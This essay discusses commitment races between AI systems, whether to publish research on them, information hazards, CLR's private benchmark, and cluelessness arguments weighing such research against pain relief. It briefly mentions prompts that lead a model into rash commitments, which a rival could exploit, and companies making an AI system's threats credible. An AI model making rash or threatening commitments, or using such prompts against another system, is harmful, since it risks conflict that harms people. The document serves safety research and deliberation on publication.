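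Revealing capabilities then makes states compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. In the main example, which has very hostile states, public information is the most dangerous case only when m is above 6. In a race that decisive, a state that lowers its safety by 0.5 against an otherwise equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 95%. In less decisive races, the danger is greater when each state knows only its own capability, though the risk disappears if m is low enough. The result that full information is worst for hostile teams therefore depends on luck playing little part in who wins.

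Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with four historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union was exaggerating its missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik made the United States hurry to catch up with a close rival. Four cases chosen as illustrations can't test the model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn in a forum summary against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

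Neither result carries over directly to commitment races. Disaster in a commitment race usually comes from both sides committing before either learns what the other has done, rather than from a winner who cut corners, as in a race to build. Quick and reliable information about who has committed therefore prevents such disasters.

Capability also matters less in a race to commit than in a race to build a weapon. A state that learns it is years behind in building a weapon may give up, but in a game of chicken, a much weaker driver can still commit by throwing out the steering wheel.

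A larger difference is that the players in both models already understand the race and lack only information about capabilities. An essay on commitment races could make players realise that they are in a race, and neither model includes that effect.

*AI race*, a reference entry from the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if people widely knew that ignorance is safer, teams might become secretive, which could make it harder for them to trust each other. It also suggests that public figures who describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest may hinder cooperation and make conflict worse. The entry doesn't measure either effect, but both are ways in which an accurate account of a race could change how people behave in it.

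### The case for working in the open

Capable AI systems would probably rediscover the advantage of moving first, so withholding this research would mostly keep the remedies and warnings from them. In response to the suggestion that people leave the whole subject to future AI systems, DiGiovanni agrees that some questions can wait, but fewer than one might hope.

He finds commitment races surprisingly subtle, and unlike the problems that a generally intelligent system will have practised on. An AI system could be very good at problems involving only itself, or at cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and still handle a commitment race badly. He thinks it complacent to assume that early AGIs will do better than people who have specialised in the subject. Even if they did, people might already have locked in bad decisions by then. He wants to know which decisions are probably bad so that he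 can advise against them.

DiGiovanni adds that understanding how badly things can go when AI systems rationally follow their incentives would help developers decide how cautiously to deploy systems that try to do what people want. Even if developers told such a system to consult a human before making difficult choices about decision theory, that human would need to understand the problem. He is less sure how important it is to start early on making cooperative commitments credible, though he thinks this work may be urgent.

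These are good reasons to do the research and tell developers about it, but they don't show that researchers should publish everything. A researcher could instead send a private memo to a few AI companies. But nobody knows which developers, officials or AI systems will face the important decisions, and criticism is harder to get in private. After others challenged them in public, Soto admitted he had perhaps caricatured updateless agents, and Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve.

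Some defences also need publicity. Stubbornness deters bullies only if they expect it, and players in Poulsen's experiment who refused to look gained only when the other player knew they had refused. If researchers shared such defences in confidence with a few potential victims, bullies would still expect everyone to give in.

Secrecy can also benefit the people who keep the secrets. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders unsurprisingly think publication is dangerous, because classified information gives them status and power. If only two or three companies knew how to make an AI system's threats credible, they would have a selfish reason to call the subject too dangerous for anyone else to discuss.

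### The case for caution

A reader may remember the steering wheel flying out of the window but forget that the road was dark. Bostrom says that a vivid description can trigger psychological processes that dry prose does not. A vivid summary is also easier to repeat, so people who hear about commitment races second-hand will probably hear about the steering wheel but not the warnings. This weakens the argument that good research will spread remedies along with the danger.

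Advice can lose its conditions in the same way. A developer could easily give an AI system the rule "reject unfair offers some of the time" without explaining when it fails.

How much this matters depends on how many readers remember only the slogan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these readers become three percentage points more likely to build a system that commits rashly, while readers who follow the whole argument become one point less likely. Publishing then does more harm than good if over a quarter of readers remember only the slogan. If half of those readers would have met the slogan elsewhere anyway, the threshold rises to 40%. Nobody has measured these figures, but a researcher can lower the share who remember only the slogan by putting the warning in the paper's title, summary and example.

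Bostrom similarly argues that the best response to partial information is sometimes to give people more. He also suggests choosing the format and context carefully when the danger depends partly on how people receive the information. For commitment races, this might mean that any description of a driver throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken should also describe the crash that can follow.

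One clear advantage of waiting to publish is that the decision can be reversed. A researcher who holds back an essay can publish it next year, but if she publishes it and then changes her mind, she can't remove it from models that have already learned from it. This advantage is smaller if developers are about to decide what their AI systems will be able to commit to, because advice that arrives after the decision can't influence it.

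Researchers aren't neutral judges of whether to publish, withhold or fund this work. As one response to information hazards, Bostrom considers giving outsiders a say in which research to promote, because scholars probably favour their own field. The people best able to explain commitment races have usually spent years studying them, so they may have the same bias.

### What the Center on Long-Term Risk shares and keeps back

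The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) publishes its arguments and research agenda, but for now it plans to keep its benchmark private. The benchmark is meant to show which research tasks on safe Pareto improvements an AI system can do alone, and where it should stop and check with a person. CLR's stated worry is that training on the benchmark might improve conceptual reasoning in general, not that it might encourage premature commitments.

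CLR treats evidence of models' mistakes differently, and expects to share it with safety teams at AI companies and work with them on remedies. A public collection of prompts that lead a particular model to make rash commitments would help its developer correct the model, but it could also help a rival exploit it. Sharing the prompts privately with the developer avoids some of that risk.

The focus on narrow failures also reduces the risk of encouraging premature commitments. If a model wrongly treats agreement on a fair deal as a requirement for a safe Pareto improvement, a developer can correct the mistake without training the model to commit earlier or later.

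CLR also plans to collect examples of how people or AI systems could lose the option of using safe Pareto improvements, and may turn them into a short checklist. A checklist suits hurried readers because each warning can be understood on its own. CLR would leave some less urgent questions for future AI research assistants, including how an AI system's attitude to decision theory affects its willingness to use these improvements.

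This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for mistakes. Leaving questions to AI assistants will work only if the assistants become good at this kind of reasoning, and CLR finds that current models mostly aren't.

Training material about commitment races needs particular care. Before training a large model on it, a developer could train small models on it, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI behaviour, and check whether those models make earlier or cruder commitments.

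### Comparing the research with relief of present suffering

Instead of funding research on commitment races, a donor who wants to reduce suffering could pay for something with measurable effects, such as pain relief for patients who would otherwise go without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pain relief would prevent 100 units of suffering and that a war between AI systems might cause 100 billion. If a research grant of the same size made that war less likely by one in 100 million, it would prevent 1,000 units on average, ten times as much as the pain relief. If it made the war more likely by the same amount, it would cause 1,000 units on average. The choice therefore depends on whether the research raises or lowers the risk of war, and a change that small can't be measured directly.

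DiGiovanni thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *1. The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), he asks whether common altruistic projects do more good than harm when every consequence counts, however distant. People have never thought of many of the consequences that matter, a condition he calls unawareness. He sees no good reason to assume that these unknown effects cancel out, though he doesn't claim that they are bad overall.

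DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't compare strategies from an idealised point of view and should suspend judgment. According to *Cluelessness*, his summary of the argument, preferring one action to another on impartial grounds requires some expectation of how the two would compare from that point of view. In his view, a project's seeming good by some rule of thumb isn't enough.

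Suspending judgment is different from being indifferent. An indifferent donor would choose pain relief if it became slightly cheaper. Suppose instead that a donor can say only that the grant's effect would fall somewhere between causing 1,000 units of suffering and preventing 2,000. If she learns that the pain relief would prevent 110 units rather than 100, she still can't rank the two.

DiGiovanni says the same issues apply to projects that don't aim at the distant future, so they aren't an argument for pain relief. Relieving a patient's pain may change where she works, how many children she has and what she eats, and each change will have its own effects. A donor who counts all the unknown effects of the research can't fairly count only the 100 units for the pain relief.

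To prefer the pain relief, she needs a reason to give special weight to effects she can foresee. Magnus Vinding offers one in a comment that DiGiovanni answers in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*. Vinding thinks we should help a stranger in torment if we walk past one, even if we can't say whether helping will reduce total suffering, and that the same attitude makes sense for many ordinary ways of helping strangers. DiGiovanni takes the underlying idea to be that trying to do good in a limited domain can be right, for example because it is virtuous, even if we can't justify a belief about the overall effects. Pain relief fits this idea very well, but research on commitment races fits it badly because any benefit would come through a long chain of other people's decisions.

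*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, June 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments responding to DiGiovanni's argument, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry. One selected essay, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, accepts that the problem is serious but argues that judging actions by their effect on global welfare makes it harder. It recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions. The reason for pain relief is that a patient will be in less pain, whereas research on commitment races may prevent a disastrous commitment or encourage one. This approach therefore also favours pain relief, unless someone can show that a particular research project is unlikely to backfire.

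*The Train to Arbitraryland*, another selected essay, objects that nobody knows how crude our understanding of a decision has to be before we should stop trusting our best guess. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding of the impartial good is too crude, and the essay disputes the most extreme version of this claim. A donor might trust her best guess about a patient's pain but not about how an essay will affect a war between AI systems, and so fund pain relief. Another might trust both guesses and fund the research if it seemed likely to do more good. It is hard to prove that either donor trusts best guesses too much or too little.

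Researchers can test whether reading about commitment races makes models commit earlier, even though nobody can work out all the consequences of preventing a war between AI systems. Suppose a project is equally likely to prevent 100 units of suffering or to cause 100, so its expected value is zero. If a test that is right 80% of the time gives a favourable result, the project's expected value rises to 60 units. The test will give a favourable result half the time, so a donor who funds the project only after such a result can expect a benefit of 30 units, before subtracting the cost of the test.

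The test wouldn't show how developers respond to the same material, and a result from today's models might not apply to later ones. Even so, a donor who mostly gives to pain relief could reasonably fund the test. Until someone has run such a test, she would have much less reason to fund work that urges AI systems to adopt particular commitments early.
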